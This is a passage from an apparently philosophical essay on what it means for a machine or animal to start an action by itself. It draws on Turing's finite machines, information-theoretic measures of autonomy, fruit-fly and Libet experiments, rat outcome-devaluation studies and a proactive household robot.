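Every machine of this type eventually repeats itself. N units, each at 0 or 1, have only 2 to the power N conditions between them, and once one condition recurs, everything that followed it must recur too. The period therefore can't exceed 2 to the power N moments, which is 32 for Turing's example. A single unit that takes both its inputs from itself reaches the limit, because it flips between 0 and 1 with a period of two. The limit doubles with each added unit, and for fifty units stepping a thousand times a second it is more than 35,000 years. Most wirings would repeat far sooner, but a machine's being finite doesn't mean that anyone would live to see it repeat.

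Turing thought people rarely run undisturbed like this, because other people and whatever they see and hear interfere with them almost constantly. He thought a man comes close to being a machine without interference only when he concentrates to shut out distractions. If he was right, a person thinking through a problem in a quiet room is more like the five-unit machine than a person answering questions is.

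### Is the clock pulse a stimulus?

One objection to calling this activity unprompted is that Turing's units change state only when they receive a pulse from a central synchronising unit, which sends pulses at more or less equal intervals. If each pulse counts as a stimulus, the machine is still reacting.

In the narrow sense, a stimulus has to come from outside the agent, so whether the pulse counts as one depends on whether the synchronising unit is part of the agent. If the agent is the five units alone, the pulse is an outside stimulus that causes an immediate change. If the agent includes the synchronising unit, the pulse is an internal event. Engineers usually count a computer's clock as part of the computer, and people don't normally describe a laptop as responding to stimuli from its own clock.

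Even if the clock pulse comes from outside the machine, it explains very little of what the machine does. Every pulse is the same, yet the machine goes into a different state after one pulse than after the next. The pulse determines only when the machine changes state, while the previous state and the wiring determine what the new state will be.

Some circuits can keep changing without a clock. An inverter turns a 1 into a 0 and a 0 into a 1, after a slight delay. If an engineer connects three inverters in a ring, no steady arrangement of 0s and 1s is consistent with all three, so the signal keeps travelling round. The circuit does need electricity, but a steady voltage doesn't set off any particular change. Electricity has roughly the role that Aristotle gave to food, since it comes from outside and the movement would stop without it. It is a stimulus in the wide sense, and so is the action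 of whoever set the machine to its starting condition.

If flashing a lamp counts as an action, the clockless ring is therefore a counterexample to the claim that every action has a recent outside trigger. Some people will reasonably object that it doesn't count because the lamp has no purpose, but the claim was only about triggers.

Some definitions of autonomy require only this. In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, the philosophers Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders (2004) call a system autonomous if it can change state without direct response to interaction. Turing's machine meets that condition, as does a swinging pendulum, one of their own examples. Autonomy is only one of their three requirements for being an agent. The others are interactivity, meaning that the system and its environment can act on each other, and adaptability, meaning that the system's interactions can change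 the rules by which it changes state.

Wooldridge means something more demanding by autonomy. For him, an agent can decide whether to do what another agent requests, which a pendulum cannot do. Boden (2008), introducing a special issue of *BioSystems* on the subject in *Autonomy: What is it?*, warned readers not to expect the various clarifications of the term to be equivalent, or even consistent.

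### A measure of autonomy

In *Autonomy*, a paper in that issue, Bertschinger, Olbrich and colleagues (2008) proposed measuring a system's autonomy by how much its present state helps an observer predict its next state, beyond what she could already predict from the history of the environment. They called the proposal tentative.

The measure uses entropy, which is the amount of uncertainty about something, in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, and an outcome that is certain has an entropy of zero. H(X | Y) is the average uncertainty about X that remains for somebody who knows Y. Albantakis (2021), in *Quantifying the Autonomy of Structurally Diverse Automata*, writes the measure as follows:

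Aₘ = H(Vₜ | Eₜ₋₁, …, Eₜ₋ₘ) − H(Vₜ | Vₜ₋₁, Eₜ₋₁, …, Eₜ₋ₘ)

Vₜ is the state of the system at moment t, Eₜ is the state of the environment, and m is the number of past moments the observer knows about. The observer first tries to predict the system's state from the environment alone, and then learns what state the system was in a moment earlier. Aₘ is how much that knowledge reduces her uncertainty. For a deterministic system, meaning one that chance does not affect, her uncertainty falls to zero.

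A memoryless thermostat is on or off depending on the temperature a moment earlier. An observer who knows that temperature knows whether the thermostat is on. No uncertainty remains, so the thermostat scores 0 bits.

Suppose Turing's machine has entered its cycle and the observer doesn't know which of the two conditions it is in. There is no input, so the environment's history doesn't help her. The conditions are equally likely, so her uncertainty is one bit. If she learns the machine's condition at one moment, she knows what it will be at the next, so her uncertainty drops to zero and the machine scores 1 bit. It would score zero if she already knew its condition at some earlier moment and had counted the pulses since.

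It matters that the measure takes the environment into account. Suppose a room is cold half the time and, at each moment, has a one in ten chance of changing from cold to warm or back. If the observer ignored the temperature and looked only at the thermostat, she would get about 0.53 bits of information about its next state from its current one. All of that information comes from the room, which tends to stay as it is.

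For other systems, taking out the environment's contribution removes too much. Imagine a robot that chalks its next turn on the floor and reads the mark when it gets there. The observer can see the mark, so the formula counts the robot's own plan as the environment's contribution. Bertschinger and colleagues recognised this problem. If a system fully controls its environment, they recommend leaving out the environment's history and measuring only how much you can learn about the system's next state from its current one. If the system and environment influence each other, you can't tell from observation alone which of them produced a correlation. For these systems they defined a causal version of the measure, which requires knowing how the parts interact.

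They also had trouble with interactions in which the system and the environment together produce a result that neither determines alone. For example, each push of a lamp's button turns the lamp on if it was off, and off if it was on. Suppose the pushes come at random. An observer who has recorded every push in the last hour, but has never seen the lamp, has one bit of uncertainty about whether it is on, which one look at the lamp would remove. The lamp therefore scores 1 bit, the same as Turing's machine, even though it changes only when somebody pushes the button.

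The nightly backup scores much higher. Suppose the program has a counter that advances once a minute and returns to zero after 1,440 minutes, and the program copies the files when the counter reaches a certain number. For an observer with no clock, the counter is equally likely to be in any of 1,440 states, so the score is about 10.5 bits. If the counter counted seconds instead, the score would rise to about 16.4 bits, but the program would still copy the same files at the same time for the same reason.

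A high score means that an observer can't work out the system's state from its recent input. This is a real difference from the thermostat, but it isn't initiative, since nobody would think a backup program showed more initiative after it started counting in seconds.

### Should memory count?

Albantakis applied this measure and several others to small artificial neural networks that she evolved in a computer simulation. The networks had to steer along a path by reacting to symbols for left and right turns. In one version of the task, the symbols always meant the same thing. In two harder versions, their meanings varied, so a network had to work out what each symbol meant and remember it. Of the fifty networks she evolved for each version, all fifty completed the path perfectly when the meanings were fixed, thirty-one did when there were two varying symbols, and sixteen did when there were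 four.

When the observer knew the last four states of a network's sensors, the networks that needed memory scored about 1 bit and the others scored about 0. But Albantakis thinks this bit probably came from the networks' surroundings. If the observer knew more of what their sensors had received, the score might fall to zero.

This calculation restates the argument about remote causes. The longer the history the observer has, the less the system's own state adds. Albantakis warns that with a long enough history, the measure may pick up only random noise in the units. A network that acts on what it has learned would then score zero, while one with a faulty unit would score higher.

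She concludes that it may make sense to discount memory for some purposes but not altogether, because memory gives a system autonomy from "the immediacy of the environment". This seems right. The networks that remembered the symbols still depended on their past, but the symbol in front of them at a turn wasn't enough to determine which way they went. Bertschinger (2009) also describes a close relationship between autonomy and memory, in a short research report also called *Autonomy*.

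Albantakis also compared the original measure with its causal version, which she calculated by setting the networks to each of their possible states instead of only observing them during the task. The original measure depended mostly on the task and very little on how a network was built. The causal version varied considerably among networks that evolved for the same task. If the causal version is the better guide, two machines can behave identically and still differ in autonomy, and no one could detect the difference from their agent functions.

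### Where the agent ends

All these calculations require someone to decide first what belongs to the system and what belongs to its environment. Bertschinger and colleagues start from that distinction, but by the end of their paper they call it "seemingly innocent".

Turing's machine, for example, has 1 bit of autonomy when the boundary encloses all five units. If the boundary encloses only unit 1, the other four units become its environment. Unit 1 takes its inputs from units 2 and 3, so an observer who can see those two knows what it will do next. It therefore scores 0 bits and is as purely reactive as the thermostat. Each of the other four units also scores 0 on its own, because in the cycle an observer can always work out what one unit will do by looking at the rest.

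Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) make a general claim of this kind in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*. They work in reinforcement learning, in which programs learn from rewards, and start from a definition of an agent as something that has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts what it does in pursuit of that goal. They argue that nobody can check any of these four conditions without first making a choice, such as where to put the boundary. They call the set of choices a reference frame.

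In an example from the physicist Niels Bohr, a person holding a stick may or may not count the stick as part of himself, depending on what he is doing with it. The boundary of a learning program is similarly hard to draw. It could include the whole neural network and its random number generator, or only the network's last few layers.

The source of an action depends on the frame as well. When a wrecking ball knocks down a wall, it would be odd to call the wall the source of its own fall, but a bird does seem to be the source of its wingbeats. Abel and colleagues draw on earlier work in which researchers identified agents from a diagram of causes and effects. Whether an agent appears in such a diagram can depend on which variables someone chose to include.

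They see the same problem with adaptation. A rule that gives a fixed action for each input looks adaptive if adapting only means changing the output when the input changes, but rigid if it means changing the rule.

They describe their case as a philosophical argument and leave a formal proof to future work. They also call the choice of frame arbitrary, which seems too strong, because people can have good reasons for their choice. An office manager who wants to know whether tonight's backup will run if nobody is in the building should draw the boundary around the whole computer. A programmer looking for a fault may need to draw it around the backup program alone. Once the boundary is set, the answer is a matter of fact. Anyone who draws it around Turing's five units and calculates correctly will get 1 bit.

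Whether the backup program acts independently depends on what counts as the agent. On many computers, such a program doesn't keep track of time itself. A separate scheduler checks the time every minute and starts the backup when the clock reaches two. The scheduler's call is a stimulus in the narrow sense if the agent is the backup program, but if the agent is the whole computer, nothing outside it started the copying. Many computers also regularly correct their clocks against a time server on the internet, so one could ask whether the time server is part of the agent too. The same choice of what to count as the agent arises for an AI assistant that runs on a timer.

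People have clocks too. Someone who spends weeks in a cave without a watch or daylight still sleeps and wakes in a fairly regular rhythm. Most of us would say he wakes by himself, because we count his body clock as part of him. If we drew the boundary around just the muscles that open his eyes, the signal to wake would come from outside. A critic who counts the sleeper's clock as part of him but treats a computer's clock as an outside prompt to the program will find that only the person acts without a stimulus. That result comes from where the critic drew the boundaries.

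## Chance and spontaneous movement

The sleeper in the cave and the backup program both run on clocks, and anyone who knew the state of the clock could predict what would happen next. Some people object that the program doesn't start its own action, because the person who installed it decided long ago that the disks would start at two. On this view, an action is self-started only if nothing outside the agent determines it, now or in the past. A purely chance event inside an agent would pass that test, because nobody can trace it back to a doorbell or a programmer.

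### Flies in a white drum

It is hard to tell whether a freely flying insect turns by itself, since anything it passes might have set off the turn. Maye, Hsieh and colleagues (2007), in *Order in Spontaneous Behavior*, therefore removed everything a fruit fly might respond to. They glued each fly by its head and thorax to a small copper hook and hung it in the middle of an evenly backlit white drum 58 millimetres across. The fly could beat its wings but not go anywhere. For half an hour, a meter on the hook recorded how hard the fly was trying to turn left or right. Fruit flies in free flight change direction in sudden jerks, and on the hook these jerks appear as short spikes of force.

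Thirteen flies flew in the blank drum, where trying to turn had no effect on what they saw. Two comparison groups could rotate their surroundings by trying to turn, one in a drum with a single black stripe and the other in a drum with an even pattern of dashes. The flies in the blank drum kept trying to turn, and the force of their attempts varied over its whole range while their surroundings stayed the same.

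The researchers did not control sounds, but any sounds were unrelated to what the fly did. They judged any remaining variation in the drum to be far smaller than any stimulus known to make a fly turn. So no one could identify a specific stimulus for the turns, though the flies may still have been reacting to their situation as a whole. Maye and colleagues assumed that the flies were looking for a way out, which would explain why they kept turning, but not why a particular fly turned left at a particular moment.

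The obvious alternative is that the turns are noise, perhaps from a neuron that occasionally misfires and jerks the fly round. To test this, the team compared the gaps between turns with several kinds of random process. The simplest, in which a turn is equally likely at every moment, produces fewer long gaps than the flies did. If the likelihood drifts at random, long gaps occur, but the order of the gaps should not matter. The team shuffled each fly's gaps and found that the order did matter. More elaborate models, in which one random process drives another, came closer but did not match the flies.

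Maye and colleagues also fitted mathematical models to part of each recording and used them to forecast the rest. Nonlinear models, in which effects need not be proportional to causes, forecast better than linear ones. They concluded that a small number of nonlinear processes in the fly's brain produce the turns, and that these processes are unstable, so tiny differences soon become large ones. Similarly, weather follows physical laws, but small errors in today's measurements ruin a forecast for next month. *Approximations of algorithmic and structural complexity validate cognitive-behavioral experimental results* (2023) applied measures of complexity to these flies' behaviour and also found little randomness in it when there were no stimuli.

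The team had less success in building an artificial fly. Their simulated agent had three linked nonlinear generators, one of which activated the other two, and those two competed to turn it left or right. When they tuned it to turn like a fly, its output showed no sign of nonlinearity in the forecasting test, and making it unstable enough to show nonlinearity stopped it from turning like a fly. They took this as evidence that nonlinear parts alone are not enough, though it also means they had not yet reproduced the fly's behavior.

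### What Heisenberg and Brembs concluded

The neurobiologist Martin Heisenberg, who had studied tethered flies for decades, called this kind of behaviour "initiating activity". Brembs (2008), who had worked on the white drum experiment, thought its results confirmed Heisenberg's interpretation. Heisenberg defended free will partly on such grounds in a 2009 essay in *Nature*. He wrote, "Self-initiated action is not in conflict with physics", as quoted by BioEdge, a bioethics news site.

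*Towards a scientific concept of free will as a biological trait* (Brembs, 2010) proposed that animals have free will in varying degrees. Brembs calls a behaviour an action, as opposed to a response, if nobody can find a stimulus that elicits it, or if its timing or strength varies so much that "response" is no longer a useful word. He explains that evolution would favour such behaviour because predators can exploit predictable responses. A fish that senses a disturbance on one side darts away from it, so the tentacled snake disturbs the water with a rear part of its body to make the fish dart into its mouth. A cockroach flees from a puff of air, but at an angle that no predator can predict. Brembs concludes that brains evolved to produce variable behaviour and to control how variable it is.

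This does not show that the turns were undetermined. Maye and colleagues describe the process behind them as largely deterministic, but say it refutes "behavioral determinism", the view that circumstances fix what an animal will do. The blog post *Is there evidence for libertarian free will part 2* (Why Evolution Is True, 2019) argues that Brembs confuses being undetermined with being unpredictable. One of Brembs's examples is an isolated leech nervous system that sometimes produces swimming and sometimes crawling in response to the same electrical stimulus. The post replies that the leech could have an internal rule such as "if you swam recently, crawl now".

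That objection is correct, and it applies to the flies too. The white drum is good evidence against the assumption, which Skinner had called an appeal to ignorance, that every movement has a recent outside trigger. But to establish that nothing outside the agent determines an action, even remotely, one would need to show that chance was involved, and neither the fly nor the leech experiments do that. Brembs says that nobody knows whether the small disturbances that a fly's brain amplifies are truly random, and that it doesn't matter for his purposes.

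### Libet's clock

The best-known experiment on spontaneous movement in people measured when they became aware of wanting to move. In *Time of Conscious Intention to Act*, Libet, Gleason and colleagues (1983) asked students to watch a spot of light circle a dial every 2.56 seconds, and to flex their fingers or wrist whenever they felt like it after the first circle. Scalp electrodes recorded the readiness potential, a slow build-up of electrical activity in the brain before a self-paced movement. After each movement, the student reported where the spot had been when they first noticed wanting to move.

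On average, the students noticed the wish about 200 milliseconds before they moved. The build-up in the brain began about 350 milliseconds before the reported wish in series where every movement felt spontaneous, and about 800 milliseconds before it in series where the students had planned some of the movements. To check how well the students could time an experience with the dial, the researchers also gave them faint pulses on the hand at unpredictable moments and asked when they felt them. Three of the five students whose results the team used said that a few of their movements had surprised them, with no earlier wish.

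Libet and colleagues concluded that the brain can begin a voluntary act before the person is aware of any decision. That early activity is still in the person's own brain, which is normally considered part of the person. Many people have taken the result to mean that we don't start our own actions, but this follows only if the agent includes only conscious awareness. The experiment therefore bears on whether initiative has to be conscious, but it doesn't identify a trigger outside the person.

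It is also an odd example of initiative, because a researcher had asked the students to flex their wrists and left only the timing to them.

### A weak urge and a threshold

For more than forty years after the discovery of the readiness potential in 1965, most researchers took it to be a sign that the brain was preparing a movement. Schurger, Sitt and Dehaene (2012), in *An accumulator model for spontaneous neural activity prior to self-initiated movement*, offered a different explanation. They adapted a standard model of decisions, in which activity builds up in the brain until it reaches a threshold and the person acts. In simplified form, the activity x changes in each short interval Δt as follows:

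Δx = (I − kx)Δt + noise

I is a steady input, representing the urge to move. The leak, k, pulls x back down, more strongly the higher x is. The noise is a random push up or down. If, for example, the input is 0.1, the leak is 0.5 and the threshold is 0.3, then without noise x would level off at 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, and the person would never move. With noise, x fluctuates around 0.2 until a run of upward pushes happens to take it over the threshold. The weak urge keeps x close enough for this to happen, and the noise determines when it does.

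With a strong input, such as a jump to 1 when somebody shouts "now!", x heads towards 2 and passes 0.3 almost immediately, regardless of the noise. In this model, the same mechanism produces prompt responses and spontaneous movements, which differ in how much of their timing is due to the input. So there need not be a sharp line between reacting and starting something by oneself.

The model also explains why the build-up appears. Researchers line up many recordings at the moment of movement and average them, which means that they select only the stretches that ended with x crossing the threshold. Because x can't change much in an instant, it was usually already high shortly before each crossing. The average therefore climbs towards the movement even though nothing was steadily preparing it. (If you lined up a share's price history at each moment when it reached a new high, you would also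 see a climb beforehand, even if the price had moved at random.)

Schurger and colleagues repeated Libet's task and chose the model's settings to match how long people waited before moving. With the same settings, the model also closely reproduced the shape of the average readiness potential. In a second experiment, they sometimes interrupted people with a click, and people had been told to press a button as quickly as possible when they heard it. The clicks came at unpredictable times, so nobody could have been preparing for them. But if activity is always fluctuating, some clicks will arrive when it is already near the threshold, and people should respond faster to those. Consistent with this, when people responded fastest, the electrical signal had already moved in the direction of a readiness potential during the half second before the click.

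If the model is right, the brain decides when activity crosses the threshold, not when the build-up starts. Schurger and colleagues place the crossing about 150 milliseconds before the movement, close to when people say they felt the urge, so most of the gap that made Libet's result striking disappears. *Free Will and Neuroscience*, a 2016 review, adds that the build-up would still help to predict the movement, even if it is only a by-product of the fluctuations.

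### Later tests of the model

Some later evidence fits the model without showing that it is right. *Slow Accumulations of Neural Activities in Multiple Cortical Regions Precede Self-Initiation of Movement*, a 2017 brain-scanning study, found that activity rose in several parts of the cortex some seconds before people moved. One would expect an average rise whether the brain was preparing the movement or drifting towards a threshold.

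*Precursor processes of human self-initiated action* (Khalighinejad, Schurger and colleagues, 2018) compared self-initiated actions with instructed ones. People waiting for a target to appear on a screen could skip ahead whenever they chose in some blocks of trials, and skipped when instructed in others. Their brains' electrical activity became more uniform from trial to trial before both kinds of skip, but more so before the self-initiated ones. The accumulator model could reproduce this only with the added assumption that the noise decreases before a self-initiated action.

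This finding is a problem for the simplest version of the model, which involves only background noise drifting over a threshold by chance. If something in the brain regularly reduces the noise before a person acts, there is some preparation. The finding doesn't fully restore the older view, because the revised model still includes chance fluctuations and a threshold.

Libet suggested that even if the brain starts an action unconsciously, a person might consciously stop it in time. *There Is No Free Won't* (2013) presents evidence that background fluctuations may also partly explain decisions to hold back. So if fluctuations make a movement less one's own, they seem to make restraint less one's own too.

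### Machines that throw dice

A machine that uses chance is easy to build. In his 1948 report, Turing called a machine "partially random" if at some points it chooses between operations by a random process, such as throwing a die. He contrasted this with an "apparently partially random" machine, which uses something like the digits of pi to make its choices. Suppose a robot turns right when the next digit is odd and left when it is even. The digits after the decimal point begin 1, 4, 1, 5, 9, 2, 6, so the robot turns right, left, right, right, right, left, left. The turns look random to someone who doesn't know the rule, but they are all fixed in advance.

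Turing pointed out in his 1950 paper that you can't normally tell by watching a machine whether it has a random element. He added that people sometimes describe machines with such an element as having free will, though he would not use the phrase himself. In a 1951 broadcast he said that a machine that imitates a brain has to appear to have free will, and that it could do so by using a roulette wheel or a supply of radium, or because the observer doesn't know how it is built. *Information Driven Self-Organization of Complex Robotic Behaviors* describes a more recent example, in which robots explore by a fully deterministic rule, yet an observer can't work out where the variety in their behaviour comes from.

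An engineer can tell the two robots apart better by resetting each to its starting state and running it again than by watching it. The pi robot will make the same turns again, while the one with the die probably won't. Nobody can run this test on a fly or a person, because by the second trial the animal has a different past.

Imagine two robots moving around a room. One turns according to the decay of a speck of radium, which we can suppose is pure chance, and the other turns according to the digits of pi. If a self-started action is one that nothing outside the agent determines, the first robot starts its own turns and the second does not. But this is an odd place to look for initiative, because neither robot wants to go anywhere, and swapping their sources of digits would not matter to either of them.

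### Whose action is it?

The philosopher Etienne Vermeersch raised a similar objection to Heisenberg's argument in a letter to *Nature*, *Free will* (2009). He imagined a teacher telling three schoolgirls to believe Pythagoras's theorem. One enjoys mathematics and checks the proof before accepting it. Another accepts the theorem because she believes what she is told. The third refuses, perhaps because of a quantum event in her brain. Only the third girl's decision is undetermined, yet Vermeersch thought it was the least free, because a random event in a brain cell, rather than the girl herself, produced it. He considered the first girl the freest, although anyone who knew her could have predicted what she would do.

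Chance can remove the outside trigger without making the agent the source of the action. If the backup program started copying whenever a radioactive atom decayed, it would be harder to predict but no more proactive. Brembs accepts this point and notes that nobody holds a person responsible for convulsions during an epileptic seizure. Chisholm proposed agent causation to fill the gap between actions fixed by earlier events and actions that merely happen, but there is a less mysterious proposal.

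### Variation and selection

In a two-stage account, chance helps to produce possible actions, and the agent then chooses among them according to its reasons, desires and character. Brembs describes the first stage as "free" and the second as "willed". He credits the psychologist William James with the first such account and lists Karl Popper, Dennett, Kane and Heisenberg among those who later proposed one. He compares the two-stage process to evolution, in which mutation supplies variety and selection determines what lasts.

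This changes Vermeersch's example. Suppose a quantum event only puts the thought of refusing into the third girl's head. If she considers it, sees nothing wrong with the proof and agrees, chance has affected what she thought about but has not determined her decision. If she finds what looks like a gap in the proof and refuses, the refusal is also her own decision, even though she might never have looked for a gap without that thought.

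Something like this happens when flies learn. Brembs describes experiments in which a beam heats a tethered fly whenever it tries to turn left and stops when it turns right. At first the fly cannot know that its turns control the heat, and no outside cue shows it what to try. It turns in both directions, feels the results, and makes fewer left turns. This selection takes place over many actions and not before each one, but what the fly learned from earlier turns helps to explain its later ones, so they are no longer just whatever its brain happened to produce. That is close to what Dretske thought an animal needed to act for reasons of its own.

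In these accounts, an action is self-started mainly because of the second stage, so the first may not need real chance. If an unpredictable but deterministic process had produced the girl's thought, she would have examined the proof just as carefully. A machine that took its options from the digits of pi could select among them as well as one that rolled a die. Two-stage accounts therefore give chance a sensible role, but they don't support the idea that an action must be undetermined to be self-started. Someone like Kane, who thinks that a free choice requires a really open future, would disagree.

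Machines can have both stages. A new version of the backup program could try random starting times for a month, record how long each copy takes, and settle on 3.40 in the morning because the network is quietest then. Nobody gave it that time, and its installer may be surprised to find the disks running. The program arrived at 3.40 through its own trials, but it is set to select for speed because the installer prefers quick copies.

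## Acting for a goal before anything demands it

The backup program settled on 3.40 only after making slow copies at other times. A program that could predict network traffic might have chosen a quiet hour without trying the busy ones. When engineers call a machine proactive, they often mean that it predicts what will happen, compares that with what somebody wants, and acts early if the two don't match.

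Having a goal is not enough to make a program act before anything demands it. Wooldridge observed that any ordinary procedure has a goal. A compiler, which translates a program into instructions for a computer, reaches its goal without foresight because the text it is translating doesn't change while it works. Foresight becomes useful in what Wooldridge calls a dynamic environment, where things change for reasons other than the agent's own actions. There the agent has to stick to its goal and still respond to changes, and he wants the response to come "in time for the reaction to be of some use". Sometimes that means acting before the change happens, as with a hail warning, which is of little use to someone already caught in the hail.

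In *On Proactive Human–AI Systems*, Grosinger (2022) started from organisational psychology, which defines proactive behaviour as anticipatory, self-initiated action meant to affect people or their surroundings. For machines, she added that the action must come from reasoning. She counted an action as reactive if it came from a fixed rule set off by an outside trigger, and she complained that many systems described as proactive work this way.

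This is a stronger sense of "proactive" than acting towards a goal when no present event calls for it. The nightly backup is already proactive in the weaker sense. It even copies the files before any disk has failed, but only because its installer foresaw that disks might fail. Acting early therefore doesn't show that the agent itself foresaw anything.

### Rats and spoiled food

Psychologists had a similar problem with rats. When a hungry rat presses a lever and gets food, someone watching can't tell why it pressed. The rat may expect the food and want it, or earlier rewards may have strengthened a link between the sight of the lever and the movement, so that the rat now presses without anticipating food.

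Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, separated the two explanations by changing what the food was worth to the rat. They trained hungry rats to press a lever for one food and also gave them a second food that did not depend on pressing. They then gave one group an aversion to the lever's food and a control group an aversion to the other food. When the rats could press the lever again, but without receiving any food, those with an aversion to the lever's food pressed less than the control group. A later check showed that the control group's aversion was about as strong, so a weaker aversion could not explain why that group pressed more.

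No food came in the final test, so neither group could learn anything new from pressing the lever. If pressing had produced the spoiled food, each mouthful could have punished the rat and gradually weakened the link between lever and movement. The rats apparently combined two things they had learned separately, that pressing brings this food and that this food is now disgusting.

Psychologists call this method outcome devaluation and still use it, sometimes in a gentler form. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, the researchers let mice fill up on a flavoured drink for 45 minutes before the test. One day the drink had the flavour the mice had earned by pressing, and another day it had a different flavour. Mice with limited training pressed less after filling up on the flavour they had earned.

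The value that an animal acts on can also be out of date. *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005) describes earlier experiments in which thirsty rats pressed a lever for sugar solution and then became ill from a single injection of lithium chloride. In a later test, the rats pressed less only if they had tasted the solution again after the illness. Robert Rescorla found that rats could press less even without this second taste.

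To find out why, Balleine and colleagues trained rats to perform two actions in a row for sugar, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever. After the illness, the rats did less of the second action without tasting the sugar again, but they did less of the first only after another taste. So actions close to a reward and actions further from it may depend on its value in different ways, even within a single sequence.

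### When an action becomes a habit

A well-practised rat may keep pressing a lever for food it would refuse if offered. Bouton (2021), in *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*, calls this a habit, meaning that the situation evokes the action without any thought of the outcome. A habit is therefore much closer to what people mean by a mere response to a stimulus.

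Practice alone doesn't always produce a habit. When rats can press a lever freely for long periods, about 360 rewarded presses may be enough. In one of Bouton's experiments, rats could earn food only while a 30-second tone was on, and they earned it in only about half of the tones. After 66 sessions and about 1,054 rewarded presses, they still pressed less when the food was devalued, which showed that they had not formed a habit. When every tone brought food, the rats did form one. Bouton suggests that animals pay less attention to what they are doing once its result is predictable. A surprising reward or a change of surroundings can make the action goal-directed again.

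Extensive training therefore does not always turn an action into a habit, contrary to the usual account. *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action*, a 2019 review, reports that in many studies actions did not become habitual even after extensive training. In *Maintained goal-directed control with overtraining on ratio schedules*, Garr, Padovan-Hernandez and colleagues (2021) found that rats' goal-directed control lasted and even seemed to grow when food depended on the number of presses.

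A rat that ignores devaluation may not have formed a habit either, since it could be ignoring it for some other reason. Turner and Balleine (2023), in *Stimulus control of habits*, looked for positive evidence that a stimulus controlled the rats' responses. They taught rats to make a different response to each of two signals, with the same food for both. Devaluing the food made no difference, and the rats still matched each response to its signal.

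A rat's behavior can also be partly goal-directed and partly habitual. In a passage quoted in the lecture slides *minor action puzzle*, Dickinson recalled that some of the pressing in the original study had continued after devaluation, and that he and Adams had suspected it was habitual.

Skinner would have called the press an operant in either case, but devaluation shows an important difference between operants. "It responded to the lever" is a fair explanation of a habitual press, but it doesn't explain why a rat presses less after eating the food and falling ill, since the lever looks the same as before. That explanation has to include the food and its current value to the rat. The illness still came from outside, so it is a stimulus in the wide sense.

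### Changing what an action does

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes a similar criterion that also covers machines. Roughly, an agent is a system that would adapt its policy (its rule for choosing actions) if its actions affected the world differently. A firm would probably change its prices if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that is the perfect size to block a pipe would not change if the pipe were wider, so it is not an agent.

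Their main example is a mouse on the middle square of three. It can choose left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up where it meant to go only 75% of the time and slides the opposite way otherwise. There is cheese on the right 90% of the time and on the left 10% of the time. The mouse's chances of getting the cheese are:

choose right: 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

choose left: 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.30

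It should choose right. If somebody moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, the two chances swap, and a mouse that knows this should choose left. Suppose instead that the cheese stays on the right but the ice gets so bad that the mouse slides the wrong way 75% of the time. This also swaps the chances, and the mouse should choose left to end up on the right. A mouse that always heads towards the cheese would get this wrong.

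Kenton and colleagues turned this idea into a procedure. An experimenter changes how the mouse's choice affects its position, or how its position affects its reward, and checks whether the mouse's decision rule changes too. Given enough such experiments, and under certain assumptions, their algorithms can identify which parts of a system are decisions and which outcomes those decisions are for. Outcome devaluation is much like an experiment on the last link, between getting the food and being better off.

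The mouse in *Discovering Agents* may discover the change by repeated trials, whereas Adams and Dickinson ruled out this kind of relearning by withholding the food. A mouse that expects nothing and repeats whatever has worked recently would switch to choosing left after enough failures on the new ice, and so count as an agent. The paper's criterion therefore identifies systems that adapt to the consequences of their actions, but not all of these systems foresee those consequences.

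The thermostat fails even this looser test. If somebody replaces the heater with a cooler, the thermostat will still turn the cooler on whenever the room is too cold. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat and its design process together as an agent. They say much the same about most programs that learn from rewards. The training process adapts, but the policy is frozen after training and usually doesn't adapt. In their view, simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that created them.

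### Packing for a hike

In *Two ways to make your robot proactive*, Buyukgoz, Grosinger and colleagues (2022) tested and compared two ways of giving a household robot foresight: inferring what a person is trying to do, and predicting what will happen if the robot does nothing.

The first method starts with four goals the person might have: going hiking, going for a stroll, watching television and reading a book. Each goal has four conditions. To go hiking, for example, she needs a backpack, a compass and a water bottle, and has to be outside. A planning program works out the shortest list of steps remaining for each goal. The robot assumes the person is pursuing the goal with the fewest steps left, because she has probably already done the other steps toward it.

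At breakfast she has collected nothing, so no goal is ahead and the robot does nothing. Then she picks up the backpack. Hiking now has three steps left and the others have four, so the robot concludes that she is going hiking and fetches the water bottle. When she has picked up the compass herself, the only step left is to go outside. The robot can't do that for her, so it tells her she is ready to leave. (If she had wanted the backpack only to look for her keys, she would have got a water bottle anyway.)

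The second method gives each possible state of the world a desirability between 0 and 1. The robot predicts up to two steps ahead, first without acting and then with each action available to it. In simplified form, an action's score is the smaller of two numbers: how bad things would be without it, and how good they would be with it. During breakfast, the desirability is 1, so there is nothing to improve yet. One step later there will be dirty dishes, and the desirability will be 0.6. Cleaning them therefore scores 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, and the robot plans to do it when the time comes.

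After the compass, the sky is cloudy, and the robot predicts that in two steps the person will be outdoors in rain or hail. The worse of these futures has a desirability of 0 and the milder one 0.4. Warning her scores 1.0 if the robot goes by the worse future and 0.6 if it goes by the milder one.

The researchers ran each method alone, then ran a combined system that chose the proposal with the higher score. The table shows the combined run.

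| Situation | Proposal from her intention | Proposal from prediction | Chosen action |
|---|---|---|---|
| She is having breakfast | None | Clean dishes one step later, 0.4 | Clean dishes one step later |
| She has the backpack, and the dishes are dirty | Fetch water bottle, 0.5 | Clean dishes now, 0.4 | Fetch water bottle |
| She also has the bottle and compass, and it is cloudy | Say she is ready to leave, 0.5 | Warn of hail, 0.6 or 1.0 | Warn of hail |

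Each method missed something on its own. With the first, the robot packed her things and sent her out into the hail. With the second, it warned her but didn't help her get ready for the hike. If the forecast had been good, the robot using the second method would only have done the dishes.

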